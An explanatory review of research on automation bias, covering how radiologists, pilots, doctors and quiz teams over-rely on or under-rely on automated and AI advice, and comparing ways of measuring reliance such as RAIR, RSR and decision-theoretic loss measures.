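# Over-reliance on and mistrust of AI advice: the evidence on automation bias

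## How people decide with automated advice

People in many jobs now make decisions with recommendations from automated systems. Pilots get warnings from cockpit monitors, doctors get scores and alerts, and anyone with a phone can get a reasoned answer from a language model. The person still makes the final decision. Two opposite mistakes recur: people follow wrong advice (over-reliance), or they reject correct advice and then decide wrongly (under-reliance).

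A radiologist reading a mammogram might rate it 2 on the standard BI-RADS scale, meaning benign, while her software rates it 4, meaning suspected cancer. She has to decide without knowing which rating is right. If she adopts the 4 and it is wrong, she has over-relied on the software, and a healthy woman faces further tests. If she keeps her 2 and the software was right, she has under-relied, and a cancer goes unnoticed.

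In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The system did not exist, and the suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. The rate fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers. These gaps are large, but every reading came with advice, so the results don't show how the same radiologists would have done alone. Part of each gap may reflect the help that right advice gave.

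### A person, a system and some evidence

In the decisions studied here, a person receives advice from an automated system and can also check other evidence herself. The availability of that evidence matters most for what counts as a mistake. Someone who has only the advice must rely on the system's track record, whereas a radiologist, for example, can also examine the image. In most of this research, automation bias means using the advice as a substitute for examining and weighing the other evidence.

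Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, suggests that the effort needed to check AI advice explains much of how doctors use it. A doctor can inspect a marked region of an image in seconds, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. This is a hypothesis that no trial in his review tested.

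Many medical AI systems do not advise a person who then makes the decision. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* lists three uses of software in breast screening: replacing one of the two radiologists who would normally read each image, sorting examinations by how likely they are to contain cancer, and supporting a radiologist while she reads. Only the third is advice in the full sense. Sorting comes close, since a radiologist whose reading list holds more cancers than usual may unknowingly shift her threshold for calling an image suspicious.

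### Trust and reliance, misuse and disuse

Trust in a system is an attitude, while reliance on it is a behaviour. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), separated the two because earlier writers had used "trust" for an expectation, for a willingness to be vulnerable and for the resulting state of dependence. They borrowed a model from social psychology in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Her workload and her confidence in her own skill also affect what she does, whatever she thinks of the aid. Someone can also distrust a system and still have to rely on it, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From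 Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

A questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for watching what people do. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and not when it is wrong. They argue that researchers cannot determine from trust scores whether people do this.

Lee and See also call trust well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability, and distrust falls short of it. If the radiologist's software is right nine times in ten and she trusts it exactly that much on every image, her trust is perfectly calibrated on average, but she still can't tell which suggestions are wrong. For that she needs what Lee and See call resolution (trust that rises and falls with the system's actual capability) and specificity (trust that attaches to a particular function or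 moment).

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and its neglect "disuse". Lee and See give examples of each. In a case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. In a case of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

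Parasuraman and Riley attributed much disuse to false alarms, and they blamed designers who ignore how rare the dangerous condition is. If an alarm catches every fault but also goes off on 1% of normal readings, and one reading in a thousand is a real fault, about ten of every eleven alarms will be false. An operator who correctly learns that the alarm is usually wrong and starts ignoring it will also ignore the real warning. Parasuraman and Riley used the word "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a job without regard for the effect on human performance, and they thought that abuse encourages both misuse and disuse.

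The terms "misuse" and "disuse" suit machinery that an operator switches on or off, while "over-reliance" and "under-reliance" apply to single pieces of advice. The same radiologist can do both in one afternoon, over-relying on one piece of advice and under-relying on another. Lee and See acknowledged that treating reliance as on or off was a simplification and that it usually comes in degrees.

### How a typical experiment runs

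Most experiments follow some version of this procedure, which psychologists call a judge-advisor system:

1. The participant studies a case and answers alone, often with a rating of how confident she is.
2. Advice appears. On some cases the researchers have made it wrong on purpose. These are seeded errors.
3. The participant gives a final answer, which may or may not differ from the first.
4. In the better designs, a control group works through the same cases with no advice.

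In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants made the decision in stages like these. Small choices within the procedure can matter. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) showed participants a machine-learning model's advice only when it contradicted their first answer, because nobody in a pilot with ten students had changed an answer that the advice confirmed. This saves time, but participants learn that any advice they see disagrees with them, whereas doctors on a hospital ward routinely see advice that agrees with them.

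Recording people's answers before they see the advice lets researchers separate errors the advice caused from errors people would have made anyway. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), participants estimated the share of tumour cells on 20 tissue slides, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. The researchers counted automation bias only when a correct first estimate became wrong after a wrong prediction. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* used a looser rule, counting automation bias whenever a trainee radiologist's answer matched the deliberately wrong suggestion, although some trainees might have made the same mistake unaided. The stricter rule misses people who began with a wrong answer and would have corrected it on a second look if the advice had not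 reassured them.

Asking people for an answer before they see the advice also changes the behavior being studied, because they have already thought about the case and committed to an answer. In many jobs, the advice arrives with the case. Using a control group that works without advice avoids this problem, as one of the early cockpit experiments illustrates.

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on work from the 1990s, describes an experiment in which 80 students "flew" a desktop simulation. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated monitoring aid, which displayed messages about events and instructions for responding. Out of 100 events, the aid gave no message for six and a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map never did.

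- On the six silent events, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average. Students without it missed 0.18. This is the omission error: missing a problem because the system did not flag it.
- On the six wrong instructions, students with the aid obeyed 3.92 on average, although the instruments in front of them contradicted the message. This is the commission error. The control group has no matching figure, because people without an aid have no instruction to obey.
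- Over all 100 events, students with the aid still did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68.

The aid lowered accuracy on 12 events but more than made up for it on the other 88, where its users got 83.03 right and the control group got 71.85. Per event, good advice gained about 0.13 correct responses and bad advice lost about 0.52. At those rates, the aid would stop improving overall accuracy once it gave bad advice on roughly one event in five. This estimate assumes people would behave the same way with a much worse aid, which is doubtful, but it shows how much an aid's apparent benefit depends on how often researchers make it fail.

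Skitka's students trusted the aid less than its accuracy warranted, yet still followed most of its wrong instructions. Afterwards, they estimated that it had been about 82% accurate, both in flagging events and in giving correct instructions, when the true figure was 94% for each.

### What seeded errors leave open

Because the researchers decide when the advice is wrong, and know the right answer, they can say with some confidence that wrong advice changes people's decisions. Their experiments are less useful for estimating how often this happens at work, because the researchers also set the error rates. In one experiment, 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong, or 30%. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), a word-puzzle experiment, had the same error rate, using stored GPT-4 outputs that the researchers had fixed at 70% accuracy. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors in the error group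 got language-model suggestions with serious mistakes in three of six cases.

Sánchez notes that the system's error rate in the mammography experiment far exceeds that of systems in clinical use. Experiments use such high rates because, if a system erred only once in a hundred cases, a radiologist would have to read 1,200 mammograms to encounter 12 errors, and very few would volunteer.

It is unclear which way the frequent errors in laboratory studies distort the results. Participants who see many errors may grow suspicious, so experiments may understate how readily people follow a rare mistake. But Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions in a row, which gave the supposed system credibility, and no patient's health depended on the answers. Real errors may also occur in harder cases than the ones experimenters pick. Laboratory percentages therefore can't reliably predict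 how many errors would occur across a hospital's caseload.

Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used novices, and seven simulated the AI. Expertise seems to matter, though the studies disagree on how much. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the inexperienced readers' share of "unremarkable" ratings dropped from 63.3% to 23.3%, while the very experienced readers' share stayed at 63.3%. But each group made only 30 readings in each condition, so this is weak evidence that experts resist wrong AI advice. In the mammography experiment, it misled very experienced readers too.

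In MASAI, a Swedish field trial that randomised 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard mammogram reading, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, according to Sánchez, and their reading workload was 44% lower with AI. This is compatible with the laboratory findings, because MASAI measured the combined performance of radiologists and software at the software's real error rate, while the mammography experiment measured what happens when the advice is wrong. A programme can find more cancers overall and still miss some because radiologists rely on wrong advice, just as Skitka's students scored higher with an aid that misled them.

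### From cockpit monitors to language models

The research began in aviation. In the 1990s the advice typically came from a monitor that reported on a gauge, and the person could check it by looking at the gauge. Researchers later found the same pattern in clinical decision support, software that gives doctors alerts, risk scores or a suggested diagnosis. Checking this advice meant reading an image or a patient's record, which took years of training.

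Language models have changed automated advice again, since it now often comes with an argument. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) describes an experiment in which people reported illegal posts under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. One group worked without AI help. The others had AI help on two posts, and on one of those posts it pointed to the wrong legal provision. Like the cockpit studies, the experiment used a control group and planted errors, but here half of the advice was wrong.

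The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, describes automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It lists this among the risks to human autonomy, along with declining skills and emotional dependence on chatbots. Its main evidence is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

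Large companies use similar, and sometimes broader, language in public. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes Salesforce on users who "overly trust AI outputs without critical analysis". But the study's category for this risk, "overreliance and unsafe use", also covers emotional attachment to AI systems, which has little to do with how a radiologist responds to a wrong BI-RADS category.

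Under-reliance gets less attention in these documents. An exception is *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, which covers both the tendency to over-rely on AI and the tendency to reject its output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that little is known about either behaviour outside the laboratory, because independent researchers have limited access to records of real-world use and hardly any studies follow users over time.

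## Measuring too much and too little reliance

To measure reliance, researchers need to know, for each case, whether the decision-maker was right before she saw the advice, whether the advice was right, and whether her final answer was right. The first two facts sort the cases into four cells. The table below fills in these cells for an imaginary decision-maker who answers 200 yes-or-no questions. She gets 140 right on her own, and the advice is right on 160.

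| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First answer right** | 110 cases. She keeps her answer every time. | 30 cases. She keeps her answer in 18 and gives way in 12. |
| **First answer wrong** | 50 cases. She switches in 30 and keeps her wrong answer in 20. | 10 cases. She stays wrong every time. |

She finishes with 158 right answers (110 + 18 + 30), which is 18 more than she got alone but two fewer than if she had copied the advice every time.

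Her over-reliance rate is the share of cases in the top-right cell where she gave way, 12 out of 30, or 40%. Her under-reliance rate is the share in the bottom-left cell where she refused to switch, 20 out of 50, which is also 40%. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that count the successes in the same two cells:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = switches from a wrong first answer to right advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice. Here it is 30/50, or 60%.
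- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice. Here it is 18/30, or 60%.

A perfect decision-maker would score 100% on both measures. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that anyone will, because some of a system's errors follow no pattern that a person could spot.

Both measures leave out the 120 cases where her first answer and the advice agree. If she keeps that answer, nobody can tell whose judgement she relied on, and if she changes it, she has relied on neither. The two measures therefore miss false reassurance, as does the stricter count in the pathology experiment.

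The two measures have to be reported together, because anyone who copies all the advice can reach a RAIR of 100% with an RSR of zero. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a milder version of this trade-off. RAIR was higher when explanations included examples than when they only pointed to features of the case, but RSR was lower with examples than with no explanation. The estimates are imprecise (the gain could be anything from 0.3% to 32.9%, the loss from 1.0% to 24.6%), but a reader who saw only one of these results would conclude either that examples help or that they harm, depending on the measure.

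Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The advice came from a support vector machine, an older kind of text classifier. It was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. One group saw only its classification of each review, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it most. RAIR was 29.6% without the highlights and 38.9% with them, while RSR was 71.9% without them and 69.5% with them.

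Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlighting did more than make people follow the advice more often, because that alone would have lowered RSR significantly. This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The rise in RAIR only just reached statistical significance, and the RSR estimates are too imprecise to rule out a ten-point drop, which would cancel the gain.

### The same 12 mistakes as 40%, 30% or 6%

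The imaginary decision-maker gave up 12 right answers because of wrong advice. How bad that looks depends on the number a researcher divides by.

| Mistakes counted | Divided by | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 right answers given up | 30 cases where she was right and the advice wrong | 40% |
| 12 right answers given up | 40 cases where the advice was wrong | 30% |
| 12 right answers given up | 80 cases where she and the advice first disagreed | 15% |
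| 12 right answers given up | 200 cases in all | 6% |
| 22 final answers that match wrong advice | 40 cases where the advice was wrong | 55% |

All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 40% measures how easily wrong advice overturns a right answer, and the 30% measures how often wrong advice creates a new error. The 6% is the share of her whole caseload that goes wrong in this way, which is what a hospital manager would want to know. The 6% also depends heavily on the system. If she received wrong advice after a right first answer in 15 cases instead of 30, and still gave way in 40% of them, the 6% would fall to 3% even though she was as easily misled as before.

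The 55% figure also has a different numerator, which adds the ten cases where she was wrong from the start. The experiment with trainee radiologists described earlier used this method.

The 15% follows a formula in the review by Raees and Papangelis, which divides both kinds of mistake by the number of initial disagreements. Her under-reliance is then 25% (20/80). By this measure she looks more prone to under-reliance than to over-reliance, even though she made the wrong choice in 40% of her opportunities for each. The gap appears only because the advice was right in 50 of the 80 disagreements, which gave her more chances to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

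Published over-reliance rates therefore can't be compared unless the denominators are known and match. They often don't. Raees and Papangelis sorted their 22 studies by the definition of appropriate reliance each one used:

- Ten used what they call the traditional view, which looks only at the advice and the final answer. Ending up wrong after wrong advice counts as over-reliance, whatever the person thought at first.
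- Ten used the measures of Schemmer and colleagues.
- Two used a "dominance" view, which asks whether the technology's influence on the person did good or harm.

Researchers even use different names for the same behavior. When someone starts with a wrong answer, sees right advice and switches, this is appropriate reliance in the traditional view, correct AI reliance in Schemmer and colleagues' terms, and "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view. Under that last definition, a high rate of over-reliance could include people who corrected their mistakes.

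Thirteen of the 22 studies reported an over-reliance rate, but only eight reported an under-reliance rate. Raees and Papangelis complain that researchers somewhat overlook people who reject good advice.

### Why agreement and trust scores fall short

Eight of the 22 studies reported how often people's final answers agreed with the advice. The imaginary decision-maker's final answers agreed with it in 162 of 200 cases, or 81%. In 120 of those 162 cases, she had reached the same answer before seeing the advice, so most of the agreement does not reflect reliance.

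It is also impossible to tell from the 81% whether the advice she followed was right. She switched in 42 of the 80 disagreements. If the advice had been right in all 42, she would have finished with 182 right answers. If she had instead switched in all 30 disagreements where the advice was wrong, and in only 12 where it was right, she would have finished with 122. Her agreement rate would be 81% in both cases. Another common measure, the share of disagreements in which people switch, has the same flaw, since it would be 42 out of 80 in both cases.

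Final accuracy, which 16 of the studies reported, at least separates those two outcomes, but it can't show whether someone needs to listen to advice more or check it more. Someone who never gives way to wrong advice but accepts right advice in only 18 of 50 cases would score 158, and so would someone who gives way to wrong advice every time and accepts right advice in 48 of 50 cases.

A single score of "appropriate reliance" that combines responses to right and wrong advice can mislead in a similar way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding plain-language explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The paper warns against reading its result as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from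 wrong.

Questionnaires measure reliance less directly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a scale of trust and willingness to rely on the system followed its recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. The scores also predict only agreement with the system, so a trusting person who follows good and bad advice alike would fit the pattern.

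In the hotel-review experiment, trust ratings barely differed between the groups (4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale), while RAIR differed by nine percentage points. A researcher using only the trust questionnaire would have missed this effect of highlighting words.

### Following too often, or following the wrong advice

All the rates so far are calculated with hindsight. Suppose the decision-maker can't tell from any of the 200 cases whether she or the system is right. The advice is right in 50 of the 80 cases where they disagree, so her best policy on average is to follow it every time, which would give her a score of 160. But she would also abandon her own correct answer in the other 30 cases, so her over-reliance rate would be 100%.

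Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to fix this in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They objected that the usual definition leads to contradictions. When a person with advice does better than she did alone but worse than the system alone, she seems to have relied on the system too little. But when researchers look for the source of the lost accuracy, they often find that people accepted wrong advice, which suggests that they relied on it too much.

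Guo and colleagues start from how often a person takes the advice when it differs from her own answer. They call this her reliance level:

γ = P(final answer = advice | advice ≠ first answer)

For the imaginary decision-maker it is 42/80, or 52.5%. They then compare her actual score with three others:

- **The baseline (R₀)** is the better of two blind policies, always following the advice or always ignoring it. Here it is 160.
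- **The benchmark (R)** is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the first answer and the advice, and makes the best possible choice between the two answers. If the case always reveals which one is right, this is 190, since only the ten cases where both are wrong are lost.
- **The constrained benchmark (Rᵐ)** is the score of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the advice exactly as often as the real person did. With 42 switches she would take right advice 42 times and never give way to wrong advice, scoring 182.

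The real score (B) was 158, so 32 cases separate her from the ideal. Guo and colleagues split this gap in two and express each part as a share of what an ideal decision-maker gains over the baseline:

Reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀) = 8/30 ≈ 0.27

Discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀) = 24/30 = 0.80

She lost eight cases because she followed the advice too rarely, and 24 because she followed it in the wrong places. The two shares add up to more than one because she did worse than the baseline. By this definition she under-relies, since she followed the advice in 42 of the 80 disagreements and the ideal decision-maker would have followed it in 50. But under-reliance is the smaller part of her problem, and her two error rates, both 40%, could not have shown that.

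Separating the two losses helps in choosing a remedy. Someone who follows advice too rarely may only need to learn how accurate the system is overall, while someone who follows the wrong advice needs a way to tell when the system is likely to fail, or when she is likely to fail herself. Guo and colleagues admit that in practice a remedy for one loss will probably affect the other.

Their measure has the further advantage of accounting for how much harm mistakes do. If the person and the system were both guessing, any level of reliance would give roughly the same score. A researcher who looked only at the level might still report severe over-reliance, even though it had done no harm.

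The benchmark is hard to set. The figure of 190 assumes that a perfect reader could always work out who is right, which is seldom possible in real cases. When every case is different, as with written reviews, Guo and colleagues calculate an upper estimate by treating each outcome as foreseeable. This exaggerates discrimination loss because it counts bad luck as human error. They also calculate a more cautious estimate by grouping similar cases, and report that their conclusions held.

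They applied the method to three earlier experiments, and in each one it changed the picture.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues gave people law-school admission questions with advice from an AI system about as accurate as they were. People with advice did better than either they or the system did alone (complementarity), but adding explanations did not improve their performance further, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the advice more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the advice on the wrong questions, so telling these people to be more sceptical in general would hardly have helped.

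The second experiment, which Lai and Tan published in 2019, also used fake hotel reviews. The system was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from considering their answers as well as the system's. No explanation could have made person and system together much better than the system alone, so the experiment was a poor test of whether explanations do that.

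In the third study, from 2021, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be arrested again, with advice from a risk-assessment algorithm. Some participants answered before they saw the advice and others saw it straight away. The original analysis found no clear difference between the groups. Guo and colleagues found that people who answered first followed the advice at a rate closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. RAIR and RSR can only be calculated when people answer first, so collecting the data for them may change the reliance they are meant to measure.

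### Missed help and misleading advice in a quiz tournament

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players rather than novices. The players formed nine teams and competed in two tournaments. Their advisers were 16 AI agents that outside participants had built from models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now well behind the best systems. The researchers planted no errors in the advice, but the question writers targeted known weaknesses of people and of AI. An agent picked at random was right 59.4% of the time.

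In one phase of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave its final answer. Teams were right 42.8% of the time before seeing the AI answers and 81.7% of the time afterward. Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to correct a wrong answer with AI help, and that AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where their first answer was right.

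Both rates are much lower than in most laboratory experiments, partly because of their denominators. The 1.7% is a share of 666 decisions, and in 604 of them at least one AI teammate backed the team's right answer, which gave the team little reason to change its mind. In the 62 decisions where neither AI teammate backed the right answer, teams abandoned it 12.9% of the time. The matching figure for missed help, where neither AI teammate backed the team's wrong answer, was 2.0% of 967 decisions. So when neither AI teammate agreed with the team, the rate of being misled was much higher than the rate of missing help, although the 12.9% represents only eight decisions.

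Missed help is still more common in absolute numbers, with about 39 decisions against 11. About half of those 39 came from a group of 31 decisions in which one AI teammate agreed with the team's wrong answer while the other offered the right one. Teams kept the wrong answer in 64.5% of those 31 decisions, so apparent mistrust of AI was often trust in the wrong AI teammate. The exact rates may be wrong, because their two denominators add up to 1,664 and the study recorded only 1,440 decisions of this kind.

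The tournament also had a phase in which AI teammates could answer on their own, and a team could mute one whose answers were losing it points. Teams therefore had to decide whether to rely on an agent before seeing its answer. Gor and colleagues compared the timing of each mute with the best possible timing in hindsight. Teams muted too late in 73% of cases, too early in 18% and at the best moment in 9%. The early mutes were further off, by 9.8 questions on average. So players more often relied on an agent for too long when they couldn't see its answers first, even though the same players more often missed help when they could.

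The teams did get better at telling good advice from bad. When the two AI teammates disagreed, the share of cases in which teams picked the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds. An agreement rate would not have shown this improvement.

Teams also found the right answer in 5.5% of the cases where neither they nor the AI had it at first. RAIR and RSR leave these successes out, and so does the framework of Guo and colleagues, because it allows only a choice between the person's answer and the system's. Raees and Papangelis see a similar gap for text from language models, which often has no single right answer. The usual measures have no category for a doctor who keeps two paragraphs of a drafted letter, rewrites the third and misses an error in the fourth.

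## Automation bias: following wrong advice and missing what the system missed

An over-reliance rate measures how often people end up wrong after wrong advice, but not why. One possible reason is automation bias, in which people use the advice as a substitute for finding and weighing other evidence. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term in the 1990s, during their research on simulated cockpits. They used it to explain both commission errors (acting on wrong advice despite evidence against it) and omission errors (missing what the system did not flag).

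Skitka's definition of commission errors covers both a pilot who obeys a false fire warning without checking the gauges and one who checks them, sees normal readings and obeys anyway. A reminder to check might help the first pilot, but it would not help the second, who had already checked and still believed the warning.

### Where the definition is hard to apply

Suppose the gauges are also faulty and agree with the false warning. A pilot who checks them and then shuts down the engine has followed wrong advice, but this is not automation bias, because nothing she could see contradicted the warning. If she obeys without checking, she shows automation bias as Mosier and Skitka meant it, even though checking would not have revealed the error. The same is true of anyone who follows correct advice without checking it. Automation bias is a way of deciding, and it leads to an error only when the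 advice is wrong and the neglected evidence is right. Researchers mostly count errors, so they miss the bias when it does no harm and sometimes blame it for errors that had another cause.

Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) found both problems in an experiment reported in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*. In 2023 and 2024, 259 Swedish primary-care doctors and medical students diagnosed children's eardrums from 21 photographs, first alone and then immediately afterwards with probability scores from a fictitious AI system. The researchers made the scores wrong for three of the photographs. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75% with the scores, but accuracy on those three photographs fell from 41% to 25%.

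The specialists who set the correct diagnoses also had each child's clinical data and a test of how the eardrum moved, neither of which the participants saw. Since only 41% of unaided answers on the three images were right, many participants probably saw little in the photographs that contradicted the AI's suggestion. Hedman and colleagues maintain that following current guidelines leads to the right diagnosis from the images alone. Someone with the skill to read the images could find the evidence in them, but it's debatable whether that evidence was "available" to someone without the skill.

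In the same experiment, people who agreed with wrong advice had often been wrong before they saw it. Participants made 777 decisions after seeing wrong advice, and 585 of these (75%) were wrong. In 411 of the 585, the participant had already been wrong before seeing the advice. The other 174 decisions went from right to wrong, which is 22% of the 777, or 54% of the 322 cases where the participant had started out right.

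Even 174 may be an overestimate. When the AI agreed with a correct first answer, participants changed it to a wrong one in 284 of 3,132 cases, or 9%. People sometimes judge the same photograph differently on a second look, probably more often when the photograph is difficult. A control group that looked twice without advice would have shown how much of the 54% came from this inconsistency.

In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians and trainees to read children's records and decide whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. For half of the records, they had advice from ADIS, a program built on the language model BioBERT that underlines relevant behaviour in the notes and suggests a diagnosis. ADIS was wrong on two of the eight cases. In one of these, the researchers had accidentally left in a sentence stating that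 the child had autism, but ADIS suggested that the child did not.

Four of the six participants who saw this case with ADIS got it wrong, as did three of the six who read the same record without ADIS. Although this looks like a textbook commission error, with the contrary evidence written out in plain words, on these numbers the advice accounts for about one of the four mistakes. That one could easily be due to chance.

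### The cockpit experiments

Skitka's flight simulation with 80 students, described earlier, avoids this difficulty for omission errors because half of the students had no aid. Students with the aid missed 41% of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Both groups had identical gauges, so the aid must have caused the difference.

On these six events, Skitka counted any response as noticing, even if the student pressed the wrong button. The 41% and the 3% are therefore rates of failing to notice, and the 3% understates the control group's errors. On the events where the aid was right, the response had to be correct. The more lenient rule for the six events applied to both groups, so it can't explain the gap of 38 percentage points.

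All but one of the students with the aid followed at least one of its six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. Students who felt more strongly that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to follow more of the wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). Those who thought the aid was wrong more often tended to follow fewer (−0.44). The students reported these views after flying, so some may have been explaining what they had just done.

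Most airliners have two pilots, but working in pairs did not reduce these errors in Skitka's study of 144 students, 48 flying alone and 96 in pairs. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six silent events and obeyed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. The co-pilots had to solve multiplication problems while they monitored the display, so they could not watch it the whole time. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference either. Teaching students about both kinds of error beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions they obeyed from 3.84 to 2.59, but did not help them notice the silent events.

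Experienced pilots made the same kind of mistake in simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, according to the trade publication Aviation Today. The alerting system falsely indicated an engine fire, and virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, even though the researchers had reminded them during preparation of five other indicators of a fire. Afterwards, they wrote on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

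### Not looking, or looking and not believing

The simulator data can't show whether people overlooked the gauges or saw them and preferred the aid. Skitka tried to find out with written scenarios that described what both sources showed. Seventy students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. They chose which engine to shut down 18 times, and each time Skitka told them how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01. The students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable. For 69 other students given a scenario about an overheating car, the average was −0.01.

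Skitka concluded that people in the simulator obeyed wrong instructions because they had not checked the gauges. She reasoned that if they had seen the gauges and discounted them, the students in the scenarios should have favoured the computer too. Her reasoning is plausible, but it compares a busy simulator with a paper exercise that gave the reliability of each source as a number and put nobody under pressure. The students also differed from one another in ways the averages don't show. In the aircraft scenario the most common scores were −0.33 and 0.33, so some students leaned towards the gauges and others towards the computer.

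A recent eye-tracking experiment gives some support to Skitka's explanation. Sánchez reports that ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts, in a test set that contained unusually many AI errors. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. These misses are omission errors by professionals, and the 32-point fall is close to the gap in the cockpit experiment. The readers' eye movements changed only when the prompts were wrong, so the prompts seem to have affected where the readers looked as well as what they concluded. However, ten readers are too few to confirm Skitka's explanation.

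Failing to look explains less about the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, because the 27 radiologists presumably looked at each mammogram to rate it. But whether a faint shadow is benign or suspicious is a matter of judgement, and a suggested rating may change how the shadow appears. Skitka had considered that advice might bias how people interpret the other evidence, but her scenarios could not test this properly because a gauge that reads "normal" leaves little to interpret.

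### Doctors with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output. In the summer of 2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual reference works. Half of the doctors were offered the model's unaltered recommendations, while the other half were offered a set in which the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six.

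Doctors with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on a rubric that covered diagnoses, supporting evidence and next steps, while those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

This average understates the loss when a doctor read a wrong recommendation. Only half of the cases contained errors, so if they accounted for all the harm, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the others were unaffected, the loss among those who consulted it was closer to 40 points on the cases with errors. This rough estimate also assumes that doctors who ignored the model were otherwise similar to those who used it.

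The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so some of the difference reflects the help that the control group got from good recommendations. The mammography experiment has the same weakness. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did include a baseline without AI, and wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below it. The Pakistani trial also had no untrained doctors. As Sánchez notes, it shows that the course did not make these doctors immune to automation bias but cannot show whether it helped. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) has since tested another remedy.

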